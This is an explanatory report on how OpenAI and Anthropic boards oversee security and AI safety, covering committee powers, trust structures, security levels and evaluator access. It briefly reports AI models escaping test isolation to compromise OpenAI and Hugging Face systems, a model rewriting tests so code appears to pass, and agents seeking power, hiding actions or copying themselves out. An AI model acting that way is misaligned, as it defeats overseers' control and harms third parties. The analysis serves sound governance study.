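# Conflicts between security hardening and independent safety oversight on AI company boards

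## What do security and safety mean at an AI company, and what can a board committee do?

Companies that develop advanced AI must protect their models and computer systems from thieves, spies and saboteurs, and must also find out whether the models themselves could cause serious harm. The board of directors, which supervises the company's executives, has final responsibility for both jobs, but boards usually hand the detailed work to a committee of a few directors. OpenAI (2024) gave a single Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the task of advising its board on "critical safety and security decisions". A company could instead set up a separate committee for each job. Directors work part-time, so the time a joint committee spends on stolen passwords leaves less for examining how the models behave. However, the two subjects overlap often enough that a committee responsible for only one may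 miss part of a problem. It is not obvious which of these two effects is stronger.

### Security, safety and alignment

Security is protection against theft, intrusion, sabotage and leaks. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define it as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They say a security problem has an asset worth taking, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in. An AI company's most valuable asset is often its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Security hardening means making theft, tampering and misuse harder, whether by outsiders, employees or AI agents.

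Lin and colleagues use "safety" to mean the avoidance of unintended harm. They explain how it differs from security with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice can attach a checksum, a number she computes from the message, and Bob can recompute it to see whether noise has changed anything. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and attaches a new checksum to match. To catch Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. People skilled at catching accidents may therefore have the wrong tools for catching enemies, and vice versa.

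Deliberate misuse can be classed as a security or a safety problem. If someone tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code, Lin and colleagues count that as a security failure because a hostile person caused it. They acknowledge that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a broad review of the risks of advanced AI, counts it under safety. The wider meaning of safety is more practical for a board, because a customer can ask a model for help with a weapon without breaking into anything, and the company needs to know whether the model would help. Safety in this sense means preventing harm from a model's own behavior or from its use. Safety oversight means that people who do not run the work check whether a company's AI systems could cause serious harm and whether its safeguards are adequate. Catastrophic risk covers the most serious cases, which are mass casualties, very large damage or lasting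 loss of human control over AI systems.

Alignment is the part of safety concerned with whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. The word also refers to the research that tries to ensure it does. The worst outcome alignment researchers worry about is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside the limits set for them and the people responsible cannot promptly stop them. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, described a "meaningful risk" of this happening in the very near term.

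Some problems clearly belong to either security or alignment. If an intruder uses a stolen password to copy the weights of a well-behaved model, the company has a security problem. It is an alignment problem if a programmer asks a model to fix a faulty program and the model rewrites the tests so that the program appears to pass. Stronger security would not have prevented this, because nobody attacked the system.

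OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a 2026 incident that involved both security and safety. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests could measure the full risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was a security problem because the test environment failed to contain the models, and a safety problem because nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The incident doesn't fit easily into Lin and colleagues' scheme because the intruder was OpenAI's own product, while their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organizations, states and malicious insiders.

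### How a board works

Shareholders own a company's stock, but American corporate law gives the board the authority to run the company, as Open Casebook, a collection of law-school teaching texts, explains. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* is the most important provision, because so many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. It requires that a corporation's business be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. In practice, the directors appoint a chief executive, who runs the company day to day with the other executives. The board supervises, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive.

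Executives sometimes sit on the board, which leaves them supervising themselves. This makes it important to have independent directors, who are not executives and have no tie to the company that would bias their judgment. Under the New York Stock Exchange's *303A.02 Independence Tests*, a director of a listed company counts as independent only once the board has determined that he or she has "no material relationship" with the company, either directly or through another organization. The test covers only ties, so a director can pass it without knowing anything about computer security or alignment.

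A full board has too much business to examine any one subject closely. Delaware law allows it to delegate almost all of its authority to committees of directors, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*. A committee's charter sets out its duties, powers, membership and access to information. According to FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence*, companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must have committees for auditing, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each with a written charter and made up entirely of independent directors. The exchange does not require a committee for safety or security, so a company that wants one can largely write the charter as it likes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the safety policies of twelve AI companies, found oversight by a board-level risk committee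 at only three.

### The legal duty of oversight

Delaware law does set a minimum for board oversight, named after Caremark, a health-care company that paid out about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The judge, Allen (1996), held in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system exists and gives them the information they need. But only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable, and Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006.

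*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened directors' duty of oversight. The case arose after listeria, a dangerous bacterium, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries and killed three people (Skadden, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously let the shareholders' suit go ahead. *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (Markel, Morduchowitz and Catalano, 2022) quotes the central passage, in which the court called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell and found that the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system of its own for monitoring it. Directors are still liable only if they acted in bad faith, though the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes the court's inquiry as sharper where a risk is critical to the business. Oversight claims remain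 hard to win. In August 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed claims against Boeing's directors, whose board had received detailed safety reports, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who are lawyers for Boeing.

How far the Caremark duty reaches at an AI company is uncertain. The Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* points out that Delaware's courts have set no clear standard for what is mission critical, and Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* finds no final Delaware decision that applies Caremark to a failure of AI governance. In a 2021 suit over the hotel company Marriott, which Markel and colleagues discuss, the court called cybersecurity "an area of consequential risk that spans modern business sectors" but dismissed the claims because the directors had tried in good faith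 to have a reporting system. It would be hard to argue that model theft or dangerous model behavior is a side issue for a company whose whole business is the model. Even so, *Marchand* left directors "great discretion to design context- and industry-specific approaches", so either a joint committee or separate committees could satisfy the law.

### A committee's four levers

What a committee achieves with that discretion depends on its agenda, the information it receives, its outside advisers, and its power to approve or stop what the company does.

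Blue Bell's directors had no standing agenda for food safety. *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (Mundiya, Eaton and colleagues, 2019) describes a board with no food-safety committee, no protocol requiring managers to raise concerns and no regular schedule for discussing them. For an agenda to work, the subject needs a fixed place on it and the committee's chair, not the executives, must control the rest. On a joint committee, safety and security each need their own item, because a combined "safety and security" item can come up every quarter without any discussion of alignment.

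Blue Bell's board also lacked information. Managers had test reports of listeria in some of the plants, but Skadden notes that the board's minutes contain no discussion of them. A committee needs the right to demand reports and enough knowledge to see what they leave out. OpenAI's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, lets the SSC require reports and information from the company's leadership. That is a real power, but the answers come from the people whose work the committee is checking. So a committee also depends on staff lower down who feel free to speak. After OpenAI dismissed them in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SSC in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff "see risks before anyone else".

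Outside advisers let directors get advice that doesn't come through management. Audit committees of listed companies must have the authority and the money to hire independent lawyers and consultants, under the rules summarized in FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*. A safety committee has the same power only if its charter grants it. It also needs access for third-party evaluators, which an auditor's client rarely has to think about. These outside organizations, which test a company's models or investigate its safety practices, can do little without access to models and internal records that the security staff have good reason to guard.

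Committees also differ in whether they can block a decision. OpenAI's SSC can review decisions, but the policy gives the board the power to reverse them. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Most of the twelve companies in the review left the chief executive wide discretion over whether to go ahead. The power to block a decision is useful only if management brings the decision to the committee before acting on it, with enough time for the directors to ask questions. The power to reverse a decision afterwards is less useful in this industry than in most, because a company can't retrieve weights that someone has already copied.

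### Two hypotheses about a joint committee

One hypothesis is that having one committee oversee both security and safety strengthens attention to alignment. The best support for this is that failures in one area can cause failures in the other. Lin and colleagues describe attackers who cause harmful output by slipping hostile instructions into the text a model reads. They also describe models that are too trusting, an alignment flaw, and give away sensitive information to anyone who asks cleverly. Fixing one flaw can also create another, and directors who oversee both areas are better placed to notice. OpenAI's management treats the two together. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter security for research environments, more monitoring of the models' written reasoning and more alignment research as one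 program. A joint committee may also carry more authority with executives, who cannot play one committee off against another. It may bring in useful expertise too, since people who have spent careers on spies and hackers are used to asking how a clever opponent would get around a safeguard, which is also worth asking about a model that may try to evade its monitors.

The rival hypothesis is dilution, in which a body gives one task less time, expertise or authority because it has taken on another. Security is the more familiar task, with an established profession behind it, and much of it can be counted, such as intrusions, unrepaired flaws and the hours before someone noticed a breach. Alignment is much harder to measure, because a model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly outside them. Busy directors could drift toward security because they can tell whether it is improving.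 The two tasks can also conflict. Lin and colleagues point out that openness about how a model works helps people find its faults and may also help attackers. Separate committees would have to argue out such a conflict in front of the full board, whereas a joint committee can settle it among a few directors. If most of those directors come from security, they may favor secrecy without anyone outside the committee noticing.

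*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) can be used to support either a joint committee or separate ones. It argues that risk management must explicitly cover both sets of objectives, but two committees could do that as well as one. It also argues that the two fields have different mindsets, which could clash in a joint committee or be reconciled there. Either field could be neglected in a joint committee. One full of alignment researchers, for example, might overlook basic security such as passwords. With separate committees, something like the Hugging Face incident can go unaddressed because each assumes the other is handling it.

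The most direct evidence for telling the hypotheses apart is how a committee divides its hours and its requests for reports before and after it takes on a second task. A fall in the time spent on alignment would not prove dilution, because security ought to come first in a month of break-ins. It would be more worrying if the fall continued after the break-ins had stopped, or while warnings about the models' behavior were growing. Other useful evidence includes who sits on the committee and whether a finding about alignment has ever delayed a release. Incidents that involve both security and alignment are also a good test. If a joint committee responds to one only by adding security controls, it has gained little from overseeing both fields.

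Such evidence is scarce because boards seldom publish their minutes. The shareholders in *Marchand* had to use a legal right to inspect the company's records to learn what Blue Bell's directors had discussed. A joint committee should be compared with separate committees, since almost any committee will look good beside none. Even that comparison is hard to interpret, because companies choose their own arrangements. A company that already takes alignment seriously may be more likely to give it a separate committee, and any better record would then be due partly to the people who made that choice and perhaps only slightly to the committee.

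## How do AI companies divide security and safety oversight among their boards?

OpenAI and Anthropic each assign oversight of both security and AI safety to a single board committee. OpenAI's committee belongs to a nonprofit that controls the company, and the committee can halt a model's release. Anthropic's committee belongs to the company's own board, and an independent trust can elect most of that board's members. Two Anthropic executives make most of the decisions about whether a model is safe enough. Because both companies use a joint committee, comparing them can show how much such a committee's oversight depends on its powers and members, but not whether it works better than separate committees.

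### OpenAI's committee from 2024 to 2025

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, shortly after the company began training a new model. OpenAI named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five employees also joined: the chief scientist and the heads of security, alignment science, safety systems and preparedness (the team that studies catastrophic risks). Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards.

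This committee was poorly placed to check management, because Altman was helping to review his own company's practices alongside people who worked for him. However, its members knew a lot about alignment. Three of the five employees on it ran safety or alignment teams, and only one ran security. The two outside advisers OpenAI named, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, were former cybersecurity officials.

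After the review, the company made the SSC an independent oversight committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman and the employees were no longer listed. The committee lost some expertise by becoming independent, since the company's alignment and safety specialists would now brief the directors instead of serving with them. Kolter was the only one of the four with a career in AI research. D'Angelo ran Quora, a question-and-answer website, and Seligman had been Sony's general counsel.

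The committee gained power at the same time. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. That wording left unclear whether the committee could do this alone. The committee would also receive regular reports on models before and after release, and it would approve a single safety and security framework with criteria for launching a model. It had already reviewed the safety tests of the o1 model.

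The announcement gives a small clue about how a joint committee may divide its attention. It has a separate section on security with specific plans, such as more staff for round-the-clock security teams and stricter limits on how information moves inside the company. For safety, OpenAI promised launch criteria, more outside testing and more openness about its work, but never mentioned alignment in the announcement. This is weak evidence of dilution, since some of the safety evaluations may have tested for alignment, but it is consistent with the concern that directors gradually focus more on the task whose progress they can measure.

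### The committee's powers after the restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls this corporation, OpenAI Group, and owns 26% of it. The SSC is now a committee of the Foundation's board, but it oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI, including the commercial company.

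The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing the plan, and OpenAI made commitments to both. Its memorandum of understanding with California confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group. According to Stokel-Walker, it also lets the SSC require changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The power to halt a release is especially important for alignment because good test results don't prove that a model is well aligned, and a committee that could only enforce the thresholds would have no grounds to stop a model that met them.

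The memorandum also requires the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This should help when a safety concern would delay a profitable product, but it doesn't help when safety and security conflict, because the rule puts both ahead of profit without ranking one above the other.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risk, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The SSC does not normally decide on releases, so an approved release goes ahead unless the committee steps in and overrules the chief executive. Nothing in the procedure requires SSC members to act on a warning about alignment if they are short of time or don't understand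 it.

### Christiano's appointment and the present membership

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation credits him with early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He attends meetings of OpenAI Group's board as a nonvoting observer.

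The committee had been without an alignment specialist like Christiano since the employees left it in 2024. Christiano is also unusually worried. In the statement he published on joining, he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year and a 15% risk over the next three, though he called the numbers subjective and not the product of a model. He gave two main reasons. AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, which could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. Companies also train AI agents to maximize reward, which may lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

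Christiano's membership makes the committee less likely to neglect alignment. He wrote that the other members and the company's leaders take these issues seriously, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since a new director would be unlikely to write otherwise. But the committee became much stronger on alignment through one appointment, with no change in its duties, and it could lose that strength just as easily if he left. A charter that reserved a seat for an alignment specialist would make the gain more lasting.

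Christiano still advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal applies to his government work, so he can take part fully in the SSC's decisions about OpenAI's models, but the government loses his help with evaluating any company's models.

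Kolter still chairs the committee. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have all remained since 2024, it has five members, including two AI researchers and one person from the military. That would be a better balance than in 2024, but still a small group to follow everything from password theft to the behavior of AI agents.

### Do OpenAI's two boards overlap too much?

The Foundation's control means little if its directors won't overrule the commercial company. Critics object that the two boards consist largely of the same people. Taylor, for example, chairs both. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." If the SSC halted an important release and management appealed to the rest of the Foundation's board, many of the directors hearing the appeal would also be responsible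 for the company's commercial results. The Foundation's own stake adds to the problem, because a successful release makes the nonprofit richer too.

OpenAI addresses this partly by keeping some people off the commercial board. Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano has no vote at OpenAI Group. The OpenAI Foundation said of Christiano's appointment that its governance "is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The arrangement means that the committee's chair and its alignment specialist, probably the two members for whom this matters most, are not also answerable for the company's revenue. But two people can't form a majority of the five-member committee or of the whole board.

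Aprill did consider the settlement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She added that outsiders can't easily judge how well a company like OpenAI is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much. Evidence that the SSC had delayed a release despite management's objections would largely answer the critics.

OpenAI's history also shows that directors can have clear legal authority and still be unable to enforce a decision. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned within days, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review found that the board dismissed him over a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so the episode did not test its safety oversight.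 Halting one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, but the same employees and investors might oppose it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, when it sold about 1.1 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Like OpenAI Group, it is a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent and divides control between a trust and its founders.

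According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the sale closed, contains the same terms. Ordinary shareholders who wanted faster releases therefore could not elect a board that agreed with them.

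According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. They choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees.

The Trust's membership changes often. In 2026, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the October members as Bernanke, Stubbs, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank, and Neil Buddy Shah, a global-health executive who chairs the Trust, with the fifth seat empty. Cuéllar's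 move may not have affected his work as a trustee, but it shows a limit of the rule against owning shares, because a trustee who hoped for a job at the company would also have a reason to avoid quarreling with its managers.

The registration statement lists AI safety among the kinds of expertise the Trust is meant to have, but none of these four trustees made a career in alignment research. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A good governance body may be enough for the Trust's main task of choosing directors, which depends more on judging people well than on technical knowledge. The lack of alignment researchers is a greater handicap when the trustees have to judge a technical argument about risk themselves, as Anthropic's safety policy sometimes requires.

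The Trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that in early October the Trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. This left the Trust's directors with three of six votes, short of a majority, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. Mowshowitz also concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together.

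Most outside shareholders also cannot go to court to enforce the trust agreement. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that they must have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year, and must keep that share until the case ends. Very few investors could meet that condition at Anthropic's size. Enforcement is therefore mostly up to the trustees, the company and the founders, the same parties the agreement is supposed to bind.

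### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that Sharma describes as helping to oversee "model safety and security". Like the SSC, it is therefore a joint committee, at least for models. It is unclear from this description who oversees the rest of the company's cybersecurity, such as the protection of customer records, which many companies leave to the audit committee.

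In October 2026 the committee had two members. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names them as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust fills both seats, so neither man owes his place to the founders' votes. Narasimhan's background is useful for the work because drug companies have to show regulators that a product is safe before selling it, and Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. But neither man comes from alignment research or computer security, so they would have to rely heavily on staff or outside advisers in both fields. Narasimhan also has a very large company to run.

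Divided attention is a more serious worry on a two-member committee than on a five-member one. If a security emergency takes up both directors' time, nobody on the committee is left to follow alignment. A larger committee could assign a member to each subject. The full board has other business, so it could make up for only some of the lost oversight.

An Anthropic executive may have a say in choosing the directors who check the executives' work on safety. Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. KSL reports that the company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee. Nominating committees usually also help decide which directors serve on other committees.

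### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

Anthropic manages catastrophic risk through its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in 2023. The company lists version 3.4, in force since July 2026, as current. It prepares reports on the risks of its models, and Sharma says that the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the assessments and resulting plans are adequate. So management usually makes the decision, as it does at OpenAI.

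As an exception, both the board and the Trust must approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk, given the risks that other companies' models already pose. An outside check is sensible here because every company in a race could use that argument to justify a release that would look reckless if it were the only developer.

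However, the check works only if someone recognizes that a report relies heavily on the argument. If managers came to see the comparison with rivals as a minor part of their case, the board and the Trust would have no vote. Sharma also asks who makes sure that the company obtains the approvals before it proceeds, and what happens if the board and the Trust disagree. A joint committee could help by reading every risk report and saying when one needs to go to the board and the Trust.

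Apart from this exception, it is unclear when a release must go to the directors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions. Anthropic does say its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. According to Sharma, a specialist team also checks each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers.

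That check covers one kind of misuse, so a model could pass it and still be poorly aligned. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that the registration statement mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. The statement was written to sell shares, so it is a poor guide to what directors discuss in private, but it does suggest that Anthropic, like OpenAI in 2024, finds it easier to describe its cybersecurity work to outsiders than its alignment work.

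### The two arrangements compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees security | The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board | The safety and risk committee of the company's board, for the security of models |
| Who oversees catastrophic AI risk | The SSC | The safety and risk committee, with the full board and the Trust approving some risk reports |
| Joint or separate | Joint | Joint |
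| Who normally decides that a model is safe enough | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy |
| Who else can stop a release | The SSC, even if the model meets the company's thresholds | The board or the Trust, by refusing a risk report that relies heavily on comparison with other developers |

OpenAI's committee is stronger on paper, because it can halt any release, whatever management argues, and at least two of its members are AI experts. Anthropic has better protection above the committee, because trustees with no shares in the company can replace a majority of its directors. At OpenAI, the body with that power has a large financial stake in the company and shares many directors with it. A joint committee could have both advantages if it had the power to stop any release and a body like Anthropic's Trust chose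 its members.

Companies can also give security its own board committee, as Amazon has done with its Security Committee. That would protect the time available for AI safety only if another committee were clearly responsible for AI safety. Otherwise, no group of directors would have a duty to ask how the company's models behave.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lets companies oversee security and safety through one joint committee or separate ones. Companies can follow the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks them to assign oversight of systemic risk, which includes loss of control and help with weapons or cyberattacks, to the management body in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body, such as a risk or audit committee. It also asks them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information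 and computing power. The code covers security measures under a different heading but doesn't require a different committee for them.

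## Where do security measures help safety oversight, and where do they obstruct it?

The committees at OpenAI and Anthropic oversee many safeguards that work only while the company controls its models. A company can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, add filters, and suspend customers who try to get past them. Someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore covers theft as well as misuse. If any developer's model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that the developer give a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Directors need some knowledge of security to judge such an argument.

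Security and safety staff also need many of the same records. A log of who opened which file can expose an intruder, and months later it can help investigators learn why a model did something dangerous. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work. It would use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behavior by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the published principles for its models. OpenAI has said that it monitors all agentic use of its Astra model for both "risky actions and misalignment", according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*.

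An AI agent that exceeds its limits may at first look like an intruder, so security staff who monitor network traffic may notice it before alignment researchers do. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, class a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat. They expect the defenses against it to overlap substantially with those against foreign states. For example, they propose a physical limit on how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which would slow down both a spy and an escaping model. But their draft has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI, and a limit on outgoing data would not stop a model from covertly falsifying safety research inside the company.

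### RAND's five security levels

How much security gets in the way of oversight depends on how strict it is. The usual scale has five security levels, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in a 2024 report on protecting model weights, published by the American research institute RAND. The report also identified 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

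In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the scale to the techniques and know-how used to make models, and counted 44 ways of attacking those. Know-how is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few protected servers, but an employee can give away a valuable training method in a short conversation. The paper's central principle is therefore compartmentalization, which means dividing staff into groups that cannot see each other's work.

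| Level | Attackers the company should usually be able to stop | How staff may share sensitive research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No special limits |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Informally, with the teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Within formal compartments that have membership lists, with logs of what passes between them |
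| 4 | The most capable states and hacking groups, in their ordinary operations | Within compartments that each have their own encryption keys |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Within physically separate facilities, and nobody in the most sensitive compartments belongs to two |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider levels 1 and 2 ordinary good practice. Level 3 is similar to what defense contractors already do, while levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works. Companies are under pressure to move up the scale. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, although it does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. If the task force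 succeeds, the conflicts between security and oversight will probably get worse.

The RAND scale was not designed with overseers in mind. Only one of the 20 experts at a May 2025 workshop for the newer report had expertise in AI safety, and most of the others came from security fields. The report leaves each company to decide whether a level of protection is worth its cost, and companies should also weigh the loss of oversight in that decision.

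### Need-to-know rules

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate need-to-know rules with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to learn how another team's secret training method depends on the data. At level 1, she can open the full recipe. At level 2, her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary. At level 3, someone on that team writes a summary without the sensitive details, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the method, and her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see the technical content.

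Chen can accept this because she has one precise question. A safety reviewer often doesn't know what to ask until she has read the work, and a summary by the team she is checking may leave out what she needs. Level 3 monitoring also flags requests for material from several compartments as possible theft, but reading across projects is part of a reviewer's job. At level 5, a reviewer could not belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, so she might never see that a training method and a dataset, each harmless alone, produce a dangerous model together.

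Directors may see even less. From level 3 upward, each compartment has a code name, and the list of what the names refer to is secret, so a committee might not know that a project exists. Defense contractors have a formal version of this problem when some directors lack security clearances.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened staff access to its projects through a system it called "tenting". Staff could see a project's code and data, or discuss it with colleagues, only if the company had admitted them to that project. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI had used the system for its o1 model. The company also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas and cut some systems off from outside networks. The changes reportedly sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival model in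 January 2025 that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output.

OpenAI said no specific incident had prompted the changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* quotes a spokesperson who described them as an investment in security and privacy "as we seek to lead the industry". One person told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but that the company later gave more people access to the specific things they needed.

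These reports describe slower work and less collaboration between teams. They don't show that tenting kept safety staff or directors from seeing a dangerous project, and the SSC did review the safety tests of o1. But reviewing test results is different from seeing how a team built the model. Admitting people project by project also gives a project's managers a lot of influence over who can check their work.

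One remedy is to share the conclusions widely while keeping the details secret. Anthropic promises to give its full risk reports to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to all staff with regular clearance. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive the reports, along with employees' criticisms of them. This makes it harder for managers to hide a weak argument, but readers still depend on the people who wrote the reports for the underlying facts.

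A stronger remedy would give the board committee a complete list of compartments and place a safety reviewer in each one, with the right to report directly to the committee. This would be possible even at level 5, because no reviewer would have to cross between compartments. Some people would still have to combine the reviewers' findings, and their knowledge would make them valuable targets for spies, so the company would need to keep this group small and vet its members strictly. A joint committee could order all this itself, but a separate safety committee would have to persuade the security committee to let its reviewers in.

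### Limits on outside evaluators

Strict security gives the least access to people outside the company, who are often the best placed to contradict it. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the weights stay in "enclaves", isolated groups of computers inside a network with no outside connections. The company must test and digitally sign any code before it runs there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Visitors without the highest internal clearance need a constant escort, and the company logs everything they do.

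Security measures would hinder third-party evaluators least in tests that need only the model's answers. Evaluators could probably run many of these from the wider company network, where the draft allows faster experiments. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior by examining the numbers inside it, would suffer most because the draft confines it to the enclaves. Researchers usually work by trial and error, using one odd result to choose the next test. An evaluator who needed approval each time would therefore try fewer ideas, and she would have to show the company in advance what she was looking for. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit access to the most sensitive know-how to people cleared by a single country, which could exclude a foreign government's testers.

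An evaluator who works inside the company's secure environment and takes away only her conclusions adds much less risk of theft than one who receives a copy of the weights. Defenders of strict security can therefore argue that secrecy and scrutiny are compatible, but whether her work still counts as independent depends on the terms of her access.

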